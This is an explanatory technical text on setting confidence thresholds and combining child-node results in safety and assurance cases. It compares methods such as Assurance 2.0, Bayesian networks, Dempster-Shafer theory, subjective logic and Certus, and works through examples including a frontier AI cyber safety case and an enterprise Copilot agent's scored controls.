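A claim such as "the hazard list is complete" has no success rate, so its threshold has to apply to confidence, meaning how probable people who have examined the evidence judge the claim to be. This confidence is a degree of belief, unlike statistical confidence in a measured rate.

The required confidence should still follow from the tolerable harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two. If P is the probability that the assurance argument is right, then

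overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the prescription system would harm one patient a year if its assurance case is right and 21 if it is wrong. To keep the expected harm within the tolerance of two patients a year, P, the probability that the case is right, must be at least 95%. If a wrong case could mean 201 harmed patients, P must be at least 99.5%. The risk if the case is wrong is the hardest input to estimate because the case provides no evidence about it, so a pessimistic figure is safer.

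### How strong the evidence must be

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. A "measured" claim, such as "a second team searched for hazards and found none missing", supports a "useful" claim, such as "the hazard list is complete". In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) require the weight of the evidence to cross a threshold before assessors accept the useful claim.

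They judge this weight with a confirmation measure, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One such measure, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false) ]

Suppose a thorough second team would report nothing missing in 95% of cases if the list were complete, and in 10% if it were not. The ratio of these is 9.5, and its base-10 logarithm is 0.98. A team that only read through the first team's list might report nothing missing in 60% of the cases where the list was incomplete. If the 95% figure stays the same, the ratio is 1.6 and the logarithm 0.20. With a threshold of 0.7, a ratio of about 5, the thorough search passes and the read-through fails, although the two teams' reports could be worded identically.

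A threshold on the final probability alone can accept weak tests, because that probability also includes what the assessors believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby give a software-testing example, with numbers they say are invented. A correct program passes the tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, a ratio of about 3. After a pass, the assessors are 99.49% sure that the program is correct, which would meet a 99% threshold. But the example's inputs imply that they were already about 98.5% sure before the test. If the assessors first require a specification that is easy to test, the ratio rises to 7.5, while the final confidence rises only to 99.85%.

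Assessors can use odds to calculate the required weight from the required confidence, as in the driverless-car example. An assessor who starts at even odds and needs 95% confidence needs evidence with a ratio of 19. The thorough search has a ratio of 9.5, so a second, independent piece of evidence with a ratio of 2 would bring the combined ratio to 19.

### Logic before probability

Once the evidence meets its threshold, assessors using Assurance 2.0 treat the useful claims as true. They then apply Rushby's rule that the child claims must logically guarantee the parent claim, which gives a yes-or-no result. A "side-claim" states the conditions under which this step holds, such as "these are the only hazards". Assessors must also answer every doubt or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. Some doubts are negligible only in small numbers. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking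 tool may be acceptable even if 100 are not.

A yes-or-no check gives the same result for a claim that barely crossed its threshold as for one that is almost certain. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore calculate probabilities too, but only for arguments that have already passed the logical check. They use these probabilities to compare arguments, find weak claims and decide how much assurance work a less critical system needs.

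Their earlier method multiplied the children's confidences or added up their doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the top claim always came out very low and the shape of the argument hardly mattered. In the 2025 method, the formula depends on how the children relate to each other. For three children with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the choices are:

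| How the children support the parent | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must hold, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional confidences | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
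| One covers everything the others do | Highest | 0.9 |
| Independent routes to the same conclusion | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

With a threshold of 0.95, only the last row passes, so the choice of row needs as much justification as the confidences.

The weighted average is the riskiest choice. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, confidence is 90% for one hazard, 95% for another and 80% for all other cases, and the weighted average is 90.5%. That is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next hazard to occur will be under control. But if the parent claim is that every hazard is under control, its probability cannot exceed that of its least probable child claim, which is 80%.

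They then multiply the result by the confidence in the side-claim, which can also mislead. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code and a separate analysis gives 90%, the two together give 99.5%. With 90% confidence that the two methods are independent, the final figure is 89.55%, which is lower than for testing alone, even though adding good evidence shouldn't reduce confidence. If the methods are not independent, testing still supports the claim at 95%, so a fairer figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

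### One argument, several calculations

Other methods calculate confidence without a separate logical check. A small argument from *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) is enough to compare them. The parent claim is that the system's hazards have been adequately mitigated. Child claim A is that all hazards were identified, and child claim B is that each one has been mitigated. Suppose the assessors have 80% confidence in A and 90% in B.

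A **Bayesian network** is a diagram of uncertain claims with a table of probabilities for each dependency. In the version Hobbs and Lloyd published in 2012, assessors choose whether a parent claim needs all its child claims to be true or only one. They then set a "leakage", which here is the doubt that would remain if both children were true. Hobbs and colleagues use 0.1. Assessors also set a weight for each child, which is how far belief in the parent would drop if only that child were false. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for A, because an overlooked hazard might be harmless, and 0.9 for B.

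| A | B | Probability of this combination | Belief in the parent | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| False | True | 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.049 |
| True | False | 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.007 |
| False | False | 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.027 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to 0.70. The third column assumes that A and B are independent. A network can also represent dependence, but an assurance argument doesn't record which claims depend on each other, so Bloomfield and Rushby want people to draw the network by hand instead of generating it from the argument.

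**Dempster-Shafer theory.** A probability of 80% that a claim is true leaves 20% for "false", even if the assessors have seen no evidence against the claim. Dempster-Shafer theory lets them leave part of their belief uncommitted. For child claim A, they might assign 0.8 to true, 0.05 to false and 0.15 to neither, and for child claim B, 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Suppose they also assign 0.9 to the rule that two true children make the parent true, and are certain that a false child makes it false. Belief in the parent is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.65, and belief against it is 0.05. Its "plausibility", 1 minus the belief against it, is 0.95. Most of the gap between 0.65 and 0.95 comes from missing evidence, so more investigation might close it.

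The theory also has a rule for combining two sources on the same claim. Suppose one reviewer assigns 0.6 to "the list is complete", another assigns 0.5 to "it is incomplete", and both leave the rest uncommitted. The rule discards the contradictory share, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and divides each remaining share by 0.7, which gives 0.43 for complete, 0.29 for incomplete and 0.29 uncommitted. Readers cannot tell from the final figures how strongly the reviewers disagreed. Bloomfield and Rushby take the many rival combination rules as a sign that the details remain unsettled.

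*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to give every number in the argument a defined meaning. Each claim, assumption and piece of evidence gets an "opinion", which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty values that add up to 1, plus a base rate to use in the absence of evidence. Every link is an operator on those opinions, with one operator for children that must all hold, one for alternatives and several for merging evidence on the same claim. The semantics is compositional because a parent's opinion depends only on its children's opinions and the links between them, so assessors can recalculate one branch without redoing the others.

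Each link is also assigned opinions about how far the conclusion follows if the premise is true and if it is false. In Herd and colleagues' example, belief in each link's conclusion is 0.95 if its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence at the bottom of the argument, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. With mixed evidence, it is 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. For the two-child argument, with the same inputs as in the Dempster-Shafer calculation and a base rate of 0.5, their operators give a belief of 0.71. This is higher than 0.65 because the operator for "both must hold" counts part of the uncommitted share as belief.

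Diemert's Certus (*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, 2026) replaces the numbers with nine verbal levels, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each level stands for a range with blurred edges on a scale from −1 to +1. The assessor writes a rule for each step, such as "the parent is the lower of the two children, but at most high". Under this rule, if one child is "high" and the other is "very high", the parent is "high". Words are harder to misread than percentages. Diemert gives the example "We are 88% confident that our system will not harm anyone!", which a listener could take to mean that the system will harm someone 12 times in 100.

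If the parent needed 0.70, the calculations would lead to different verdicts:

| Method | Result for the parent | Verdict at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Product, with 0.9 for the side-claim | 0.65 | Fail |
| Bayesian network | 0.70 (0.704 before rounding) | Pass |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Belief 0.65, plausibility 0.95 | Fail on belief |
| Subjective Logic | Belief 0.71 | Pass |
| Certus | High | Needs a verbal threshold |

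A confidence threshold therefore means little unless it also names the method.

The gap between the two methods' results can be wider in a larger argument. Diemert assessed the claim that a car's cruise control does not reduce safety when disengaged. The Bayesian method gave 0.67, which Diemert interprets as moderate belief. Certus, applied to a slightly simplified version of the argument, gave "skeptical", a slight belief that the claim is false, even though one piece of evidence was rated much higher than in the Bayesian assessment.

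One reason is a subclaim that the cruise control can affect the car only through the brakes and engine torque. It had no supporting evidence and one unresolved doubt. The Bayesian calculation gave the doubt a belief of 0.2 and the subclaim the remaining 0.8. In the Certus version, a subclaim without support could be at most "uncertain", and the doubt lowered it further. The Certus rule is better for a threshold, because under the Bayesian calculation a developer could pass by providing no evidence and listing few doubts.

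### How doubt accumulates

Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the nodes in six published cases and found an average of 110 pieces of evidence. If 110 independent leaves must all hold and each has a confidence of 0.99, confidence in the top claim is

0.99^110 = 0.33

To reach 0.95 confidence in the top claim, an assurance case needs about 0.9995 confidence in each leaf, or a doubt of roughly 1 in 2,100. Few experts could say whether their doubt about a hazard analysis was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 200.

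Doubt also accumulates as an argument gets deeper. If each step up has a leakage of 0.05, perfect confidence at the bottom falls to 0.60 after ten steps. Diemert found that belief shrank on the way up even when the inputs were fairly high, and that the resulting figure at the top could be counterintuitive.

These products assume that the leaves are independent, but as Herd and colleagues acknowledge, several metrics may come from one dataset or one AI model. Without independence, we can only calculate bounds on the confidence that all the claims hold, known as Fréchet bounds. That confidence can't exceed the lowest confidence among the claims, and can't fall below 1 minus the sum of their doubts (or zero, if that sum exceeds 1). For two claims at 0.9, the range is 0.8 to 0.9. For 110 leaves at 0.99, it is 0 to 0.99, which is too wide to be useful.

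The lower bound is much more useful for setting thresholds. To guarantee 0.95 confidence in the top claim, the doubts must add up to no more than 0.05, so 110 equal leaves need 0.99955 each. If the doubts are assumed to be independent, each leaf needs 0.99953. Dropping that assumption barely raises the threshold, because the chance that two small doubts are both justified is tiny.

The total allowed doubt can therefore be divided unevenly among the nodes, just as a failure probability can be divided among the inputs to an OR gate. A hundred routine records, such as signed approvals, might get 0.0001 each and ten difficult analyses 0.004 each, which adds up to 0.05. The difficult nodes then need 99.6% confidence, which is still demanding but less unrealistic than 99.95%. Weaver and colleagues' Safety Assurance Levels, which Diemert describes, also work from the top down. The top claim gets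 a grade, and rules determine the grade that each piece of evidence must reach.

Dependence is a bigger problem when the children are alternative routes to the same claim. Two routes with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. If testing gives 95% confidence and analysis gives 90%, the combined confidence is 99.5% if they are independent and 95% in the worst case. With a 99% threshold, the verdict depends on the claim of independence, which needs its own evidence.

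A result of 0.33 means that at least one of the 110 leaves is probably false, not that the system is probably unsafe. In many arguments, other evidence would compensate for a false leaf. In those cases, the author should draw the alternatives in the tree and include them in the calculation. If every leaf is necessary, the low figure is correct, and switching to an average would hide it.

### Confidence in frontier AI safety cases

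The same arithmetic is a problem for general-purpose AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an "inability" argument, which holds that a model can't do the harm in question. The top claim was that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, supported by claims that the model would not help people carry out conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. In a fragment with just seven components, 95% confidence in the top claim required about 99.3% confidence in each component. They expect that to be very hard to reach for judgements about future events, and harder still for a complete case.

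One of their examples concerns a promise to take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. It requires monitoring to detect every new kind of cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), the developer to update the safety case within five days (81%), and the system to go offline within another day (56%). Multiplying these figures gives 22% confidence that the promise will be kept. Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated the example and concluded that multiplying is exactly right here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Perfect detection would raise the result only to 45%, so the promise could not meet any realistic threshold unless the other two steps also improved.

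Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the leaf estimates easier to reproduce. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts makes estimates over several rounds, and used language models as the experts. Another team can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning, though the estimates may be wrong each time. Language models learn from similar text and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different experience.

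A more modest top claim, such as "the probability of damage above a stated amount is at most 1%", may be easier to support than "the model poses no cyber risk", which is hard to believe with 95% confidence. The modest claim also states the tolerable risk, so the people affected can dispute it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method can provide the confidence that catastrophic harms would require. They still recommend attempting the assessment, because working out the numbers improved the safety case.

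### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In 2016, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence. They took the examples that each method's inventors had published and changed the inputs until the results became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby replied to the main counterexamples.

The most relevant example for hazard analysis is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have eliminated every hazard on a list. A Bayesian method gave 89.460% confidence in safety when confidence that the list was complete was 85%, and 89.996% when it was 99.9%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, the result was still 86.404%. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that this is implausible. Their own method treats completeness as a side-claim and multiplies by the confidence in it, which gives 76.5%, 89.9% and 0.009% respectively.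 They would also have rejected the 0.01% version at the logical check.

Another counterexample has 20 children, of which 19 have high confidence and one has very low confidence. If the figures are 95% and 5%, the average is 90.5%, so the weak child barely affects it. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody would judge a claim at 5% to be true, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated an average. This reply works for 5% but is less convincing for 70%, because a reviewer might accept such a claim, and the average would then be 93.75%. Setting a minimum confidence for every necessary leaf, as well as for the top claim, would prevent a high average from hiding a weak child.

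Graydon and Holloway also showed that a result can depend on how the author divides the argument. Two child claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller claims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Yet if the parent claim needs both original claims to be true, its confidence can't exceed 50% in either version. Bloomfield and Rushby call the split contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. A careful assessor would lower the confidence in each smaller claim, but the formula doesn't require this, and an author who needs to reach a threshold has a reason to split the strong claims.

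The complaint about methods that multiply confidence values was that one slightly weaker child, or a few extra children, could sharply lower the result. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and now use products mainly where each step builds on the last, or as a warning that a claim needs investigation.

The replies show that a formula can avoid the known absurdities, but only a record of past assessments and their outcomes could show whether claims rated at 95% are true 95% of the time. Practitioners interviewed by Diemert, Shortt and Weber doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". Hobbs and colleagues warn that software can turn guesses of "about 80%" and "about 70%" into a mean of 73.3662625%.

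But avoiding numbers has also caused harm, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite two cases. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. In the Challenger disaster, managers relied on risk estimates that were far too confident, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not expressed as numbers. For a threshold, a rounded figure with stated reasons is better than a vague phrase or a figure given to eight decimal places.

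### How much work the assessment takes

Graydon and Holloway also complained that the papers they reviewed "present no empirical evidence of scalability". Diemert and Weber responded with a model of the effort for an argument of about 350 nodes:

| Method | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 18 |
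| Dempster-Shafer theory | 735 | 26 | 34 |

These hours are based on assumed times, and nobody timed real users. Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each setting in a step of the argument, and they say both figures are based on intuition. The average case also assumes that software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps. The worst case for Certus assumes that the assessor writes out a result for every possible combination of belief levels, which Certus's shortcuts are designed to avoid.

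Most of the difference between the methods comes from assuming that every judgement takes five minutes. The argument has 132 pieces of evidence, so one judgement on each takes 11 hours. The Dempster-Shafer method requires two grades for each piece, one for whether to accept it and one for how sure the assessor is, which takes 22 hours. If the second grade took only one minute, the method's total would fall from 26 hours to about 17. The ranking of Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves, is therefore less informative than the scale of the task. If each piece of evidence needed half an hour, a modest allowance for a hazard analysis, even Certus would take about 68 hours.

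### Where a stricter threshold matters most

Sensitivity analysis can direct those hours to the nodes that affect the result. The assessor changes one input at a time, recalculates the top claim and compares the effects. In the Bayesian version of the two-child argument, the parent stands at 0.70:

| Change | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|
| Raise A (hazards identified) from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.76 |
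| Raise B (hazards mitigated) from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Remove the leakage | 0.78 |
| Raise A from 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.82 |

An increase of 0.1 in B raises confidence in the parent slightly more than the same increase in A. But A has more doubt left to remove, so the hazard search offers the largest possible gain. If the parent needs 0.75, the author can set a threshold of 0.88 for A or 0.97 for B and leave the other child as it is. Raising A is probably cheaper, since a second team could search for hazards, while 97% confidence that every mitigation works may require a new round of tests.

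In a large argument where every leaf must hold, changing one leaf at a time may reveal very little. With 110 leaves, each at 0.99 confidence, making one leaf certain raises confidence in the top claim only from 0.331 to 0.334. A problem shared by many leaves is a larger danger.

Hobbs and colleagues started from a real case of this kind. After issuing a safety case, the developers learned that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that had used it. The tree had no links between those tests. Hobbs and colleagues therefore propose labelling each piece of evidence with its author, approver, equipment and dates, so that a program can lower the confidence in all evidence that shares a label and recalculate the confidence in the top claim.

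The program was tested on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. It flagged a 29-page verification report because the approver had signed it off less than three hours after receiving it. The same person had approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting all of those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Because the program compares results before and after a change, this finding depends less on whether the original confidences were accurate. The remedy is for a second reviewer to check this person's approvals, starting with the 29-page report.

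## Combining the results of child nodes into a verdict on the parent

Suppose nothing is invented in 95% of the staff assistant's answers about workplace safety and 99% of its other answers. Safety questions make up a tenth of the total, so the overall score is 98.6% and the assistant meets its 98% threshold. But it falls short of the 96% minimum the company also set for safety questions. Two reviewers could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the assistant passes. They need a combination rule, which turns the results of child nodes into a result for their parent.

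| Rule | The parent passes if | Suits a parent that claims |
|---|---|---|
| All must pass | Every child meets its own threshold | Several things are all true |
| Weakest child | The lowest child score meets the parent's threshold | A minimum level in every condition |
| Weighted average | The average meets the parent's threshold | An overall rate or total |
| Any one suffices | At least one child passes | A result that each child can secure alone |
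| Weighted average with must-pass nodes | The average meets the threshold and every must-pass child passes | An overall rate, plus limits that nothing may offset |

Herd and colleagues infer the rule for combining results from the purpose of each step in the argument. If the step divides a complex claim into parts, every part must hold. If it offers alternative ways to support the claim, one is enough. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish layered arguments, in which every layer must meet its own criteria, from barrier arguments, in which one safeguard catches what another misses. In their layered example, an AI system that evaluates documents needs documented approval, scores above 95% in fairness and robustness tests, access controls, and monitoring that logs incidents within 24 hours.

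### All children must pass, or the weakest sets the score

A parent that joins its children with "and" passes only if every child passes. For example, SMIRK should brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It therefore has to avoid both missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and doing very well on one doesn't make up for failing the other.

Giving each child the parent's threshold is also a mistake when the children are steps in a sequence. If the staff assistant finds the right policy document 80% of the time, and answers correctly from the right document 80% of the time, it does both 64% of the time. To meet an 80% threshold for the parent, two steps with equal success rates must each succeed about 89.4% of the time.

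The weakest-child rule gives the parent a score as well as a verdict. It suits a claim about every condition, such as "the detector finds at least 60% of people in all weather". The object detector that Herd, Kelly and Trapp tested found 65% of people overall but only 23% in fog at dawn or dusk. The all-weather claim therefore scores at most 23%, and the 65% applies to a separate claim about average performance.

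Giving the parent its children's lowest score can produce the wrong verdict when the children have different thresholds. Suppose one node scores 95% against a threshold of 99%, and another scores 85% against a threshold of 80%. The lowest score is 85%, so a parent with a threshold of 80% would pass even though its first child failed. To avoid this, the assessor can divide each node's failure rate by the rate it is allowed. The first node fails 5% of the time and is allowed 1%, a ratio of 5. The second has a ratio of 15/20, or 0.75. The parent takes the higher ratio and fails if it is above 1.

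### Weighted averages

An average is the right rule when the parent claims an overall rate. The staff assistant's results are weighted by each topic's share of the questions, so the average of 98.6% is the share of all its answers that contain nothing invented.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average only where the child nodes cover separate parts of the problem and together cover all of it. They weight each part by its share of the concerns or risks, which may differ from its share of use. Their formula combines levels of confidence, but the same conditions make sense for performance scores.

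A strong result may offset a weak one when both measure the same quantity, as they do in the prescription system. Its budget allows 1.0 harmed patients a year from wrong drugs, 0.6 from wrong doses and 0.2 from wrong timing, with 0.2 held in reserve for unlisted causes. Suppose tests give estimates of 1.1, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three listed causes. The wrong-drug node fails, so a rule that every child must pass would fail the parent. But the estimated total is 1.6, or 1.8 with the reserve, so the parent claim that the system will harm at most two patients a year still holds. The developer can move 0.1 from the dose budget to the drug budget.

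Weights that stand for "importance" don't allow a strong result on one child node to offset a weak result on another. An importance of 0.6 doesn't measure how many patients a failure would harm, so nobody can check whether the strong result compensates for the weak one. Real hazards seldom contribute equally to the risk, but Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, noticed that whenever the methods they reviewed came with example weights for hazards, the weights were equal.

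Graydon and Holloway also found a method that combined results in the wrong order. It had one node for how often failures occur and another for how severe they are. They made up two example systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The most frequent failure was the mildest in the first system and the most severe in the second. The method gave both systems the same safety result, although multiplying each frequency by its own severity makes the second about a million times riskier. An author should therefore work out the harm from each failure before adding up the harms.

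### Any one of several lines

Some child nodes serve the same function. Lee and colleagues give the example of human reviewers who step in when an automated content filter fails. If the filter alone blocks enough harmful content to meet the parent's threshold, the parent passes regardless of how well the reviewers perform.

Whether the two safeguards are independent matters only when neither is good enough alone and the developer argues that the two together are. As with the two prescription models, a shared weakness could then leave the pair barely better than one safeguard, so the parent needs its own test of both working together.

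Giving the parent several chances to pass makes a false pass more likely, as when a developer tests many versions of a product. The tests therefore need to be stricter than if every child had to pass.

Specialists disagree about whether separate pieces of evidence for one claim can replace each other. For the claim that a program has no unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a reviewer who dislikes the testing cannot simply rely on static analysis (examining the program without running it). In their method, the parent holds only if assessors have judged both the testing and the static analysis sound. Herd and colleagues allow alternatives, but they treat two sources of evidence for one claim as a separate case and merge them.

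The disagreement over whether one passing line of evidence is enough matters most when another line fails, and the reason for the failure should settle it. If the tests didn't cover enough of the program, static analysis may be strong enough to support the claim alone. But if the tests led the developers to unreachable code, the claim that there is none is false, even if the analysis found no problems. Accepting any one passing line is safe only when the failure of the others isn't evidence against the parent claim.

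### Must-pass nodes

The company in the opening example used an average with must-pass nodes. Its assistant fails because 25 of the 500 safety answers it gives each month, or 5%, contain made-up information. The total of 70 bad answers is within the company's tolerance of 100, but accurate answers about holidays do little to help staff who ask about fire exits or chemicals.

A must-pass label directly affects only the verdict on the node's parent. Suppose a must-pass test fails, which makes its parent fail, and the parent has a weight of 0.1 in an average at the root. If the average uses the parent's ordinary score, the test's failure has no special effect at the root. Even if the parent's score is set to zero, siblings that average 0.95 would give the root 0.855, enough to pass at a threshold of 0.80. If the test is essential to the root claim, the author must also mark every node between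 the test and the root as must-pass.

### The Trustworthy AI Posture framework

Lupo and colleagues designed the Trustworthy AI Posture framework (TAIP) for organisations that run many AI agents, some of which exist for only seconds. Occasional audits can't keep up with such systems. The term "posture" comes from cybersecurity, where organisations continuously check how well their controls work. A person or a program can evaluate every level of the framework's tree in the same way.

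The organisation's leaders first state a claim they are willing to stand behind. Staff divide the claim by system component and life-cycle stage, then write an objective for each part. They list the risks to each objective and connect each risk to one or more tests. Every test result is a timestamped success or failure. Staff also give the nodes weights and minimum success rates, which Lupo and colleagues derive from the organisation's risk appetite.

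The calculation then runs from the bottom of the tree to the top, with the same steps at each node:

1. **Test:** collect the results from the node's tools or from its children.
2. **Evaluate:** calculate the success rate, using a weighted average if the node has several children.
3. **Verify:** compare the success rate with the node's threshold. A node below its threshold fails, which creates an exception record and a duty to fix the problem.

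Validation happens only at the root. It compares the root's score with a limit set outside the tree, such as a regulator's expectation or board-approved bands, and gives a red, amber or green result. The organisation repeats the whole process on a schedule or after particular events. It can also combine the results for many systems into an organisation-wide picture, and Lupo and colleagues hope that organisations will eventually share the results with regulators.

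The smallest example has a single test, a daily check for drift (a decline in a model's performance over time). The test scores 0.90 over 20 days. The threshold for the risk it covers is 0.95, so that node fails. The threshold for green at the root is only 0.90, so the claim passes. Averaging plays no part because no node has more than one child. The claim passes because its threshold is lower than the one below it, although both apply to the same score. Anyone building such a tree should decide whether 90% is good enough before running it.

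### The Copilot example

The larger example concerns FairOrg, a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff. It is piloting Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, and has released a custom agent called PolicyHelper. Under one of Australia's voluntary AI guardrails, organisations should protect their AI systems and govern their data. FairOrg's board turns this into a claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle".

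The claim has two branches. Data protection, with a weight of 0.60, covers leaks of sensitive files. User interaction, with a weight of 0.40, covers abuse of the agent and prompt injection, in which an attacker's text tricks a model into following harmful instructions. Each branch needs a score of 0.80 to pass.

| Test | Score | Weight in branch | Weight in root |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Data protection* | **0.85** | | **0.60** |
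| Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| A policy stops Copilot from summarising files labelled sensitive | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| The audit log records Copilot interactions | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Controls block unapproved AI apps | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| *User interaction* | **0.77** | | **0.40** |
| The agent resists automated attacks before release | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Protection against abusive prompts is active | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
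| Access requires multifactor login and a compliant device | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The branch scores are:

- Data protection: 0.35 × 0.78 + 0.35 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.85
- User interaction: 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.77

Data protection passes and user interaction fails, but the root scores 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.77 = 0.818, above the board's limit of 0.80. Lupo and colleagues call this result "Green with Exceptions". Under the colour bands in their drift example, where green starts at 0.90, it would be amber.

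Other rules give different verdicts on the same seven scores:

| Rule | Result at the root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of scores | 0.818 | Pass |
| Weighted average of the branches' verdicts | 0.60 | Fail |
| Both branches must pass | One failed | Fail |
| Weakest child at every level | 0.70 | Fail |
| Any one branch suffices | One passed | Pass |
| Weighted average, with user interaction as a must-pass node | 0.818, but a must-pass node failed | Fail |

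Passing the parent when any one branch passes is the wrong rule here, because good file labels can't replace resistance to attacks. Under the weakest-child rule, data protection would also fail, because its lowest test score is 0.78.

Under the weighted average, the attack test's score could fall from 0.70 to about 0.61 before the root dropped below 0.80. The test's weight in the root is only 0.20, so a fall of 0.09 lowers the root by less than 0.02. The score of 0.70 is itself uncertain, because three of ten attacks succeeded and ten attacks are too few to estimate the true success rate well.

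If every attack succeeded but the other six tests were perfect, the root would still pass, with a score of exactly 0.80. In general, when scores run from 0 to 1, a child can fail completely without failing its parent if its weight is no more than 1 minus the parent's threshold. In FairOrg's tree, this is true of five of the seven tests. The other two, which cover the labels and the policy that uses them, each have enough weight to fail the root alone.

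Making the attack test a must-pass node closes this gap only if its threshold is high enough. With a minimum of 0.65, the test would pass and the verdict would again depend on the average. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year to take over PolicyHelper, and FairOrg can tolerate two successes. The agent then has to resist 98% of the attempts. A score of 0.70 would mean 30 successful attacks a year, and a score of 0.80, the threshold for the branch, would mean 20.

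### Passing up scores or verdicts

Lupo and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of what a child node passes to its parent. In one passage, it passes its success or failure. In their step-by-step instructions and arithmetic, it passes its success rate. If FairOrg followed the first description, data protection would contribute 1 and user interaction 0, for a root score of 0.60 and a clear fail. The board could therefore see green or red depending on which description the programmer followed.

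Passing verdicts up the tree doesn't generally prevent masking, in which strong results hide a weak one. It works for FairOrg because the failed branch has a large weight, but in a tree with ten equal branches, one failure would give the root 0.90 and a pass. Averaging verdicts can also be more lenient than averaging scores. If the root's threshold were 0.90 and both branches passed with 0.81, averaging their verdicts would give 1.00 and a pass, while averaging their scores would give 0.81 and a fail.

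A node should report both its score and its verdict to its parent, because a verdict doesn't show whether the branch scored 0.79 or 0.10, and a score of 0.77 doesn't show that the branch needed 0.80 to pass. It should also report the names of any must-pass nodes that failed. The parent's rule should specify which of these it uses.

### The masking objection

Critics of averaging object that strength in one area can hide a dangerous weakness in another. Graydon and Holloway show this with a method that rates each claim from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied) and averages upward with equal weights. In their example, a system has ten hazards, and nine have perfect evidence. For the tenth, the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that the hazard probably isn't under control, which they rate −1.

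The claim that all ten hazards are under control scores (9 × 2 − 1) / 10, or 1.7. Averaging this with a perfect score for hazard identification gives the top claim 1.85, close to the maximum of 2. The result again depends on how the author divides the argument. When Graydon and Holloway merged the nine well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the top score fell to 1.25.

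Six of the 12 methods they examined let good evidence mask missing or contrary evidence. The same objection applies to a pattern that Lee and colleagues suggest for AI systems whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. It merges measures of consistency, capability and behaviour in adversarial games into one index, then compares the index with that of an existing system. A new system's greater consistency could therefore offset worse behaviour in the games. Requiring the new system to be no worse than the existing one on any of the three measures would prevent this.

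Lupo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can dilute local failures. They reply that each node is checked against its own threshold before its score moves up, that every failed risk creates an exception record, and that the root can be marked "Green with Exceptions" instead of a plain pass. The failure therefore stays visible, and someone has to fix it.

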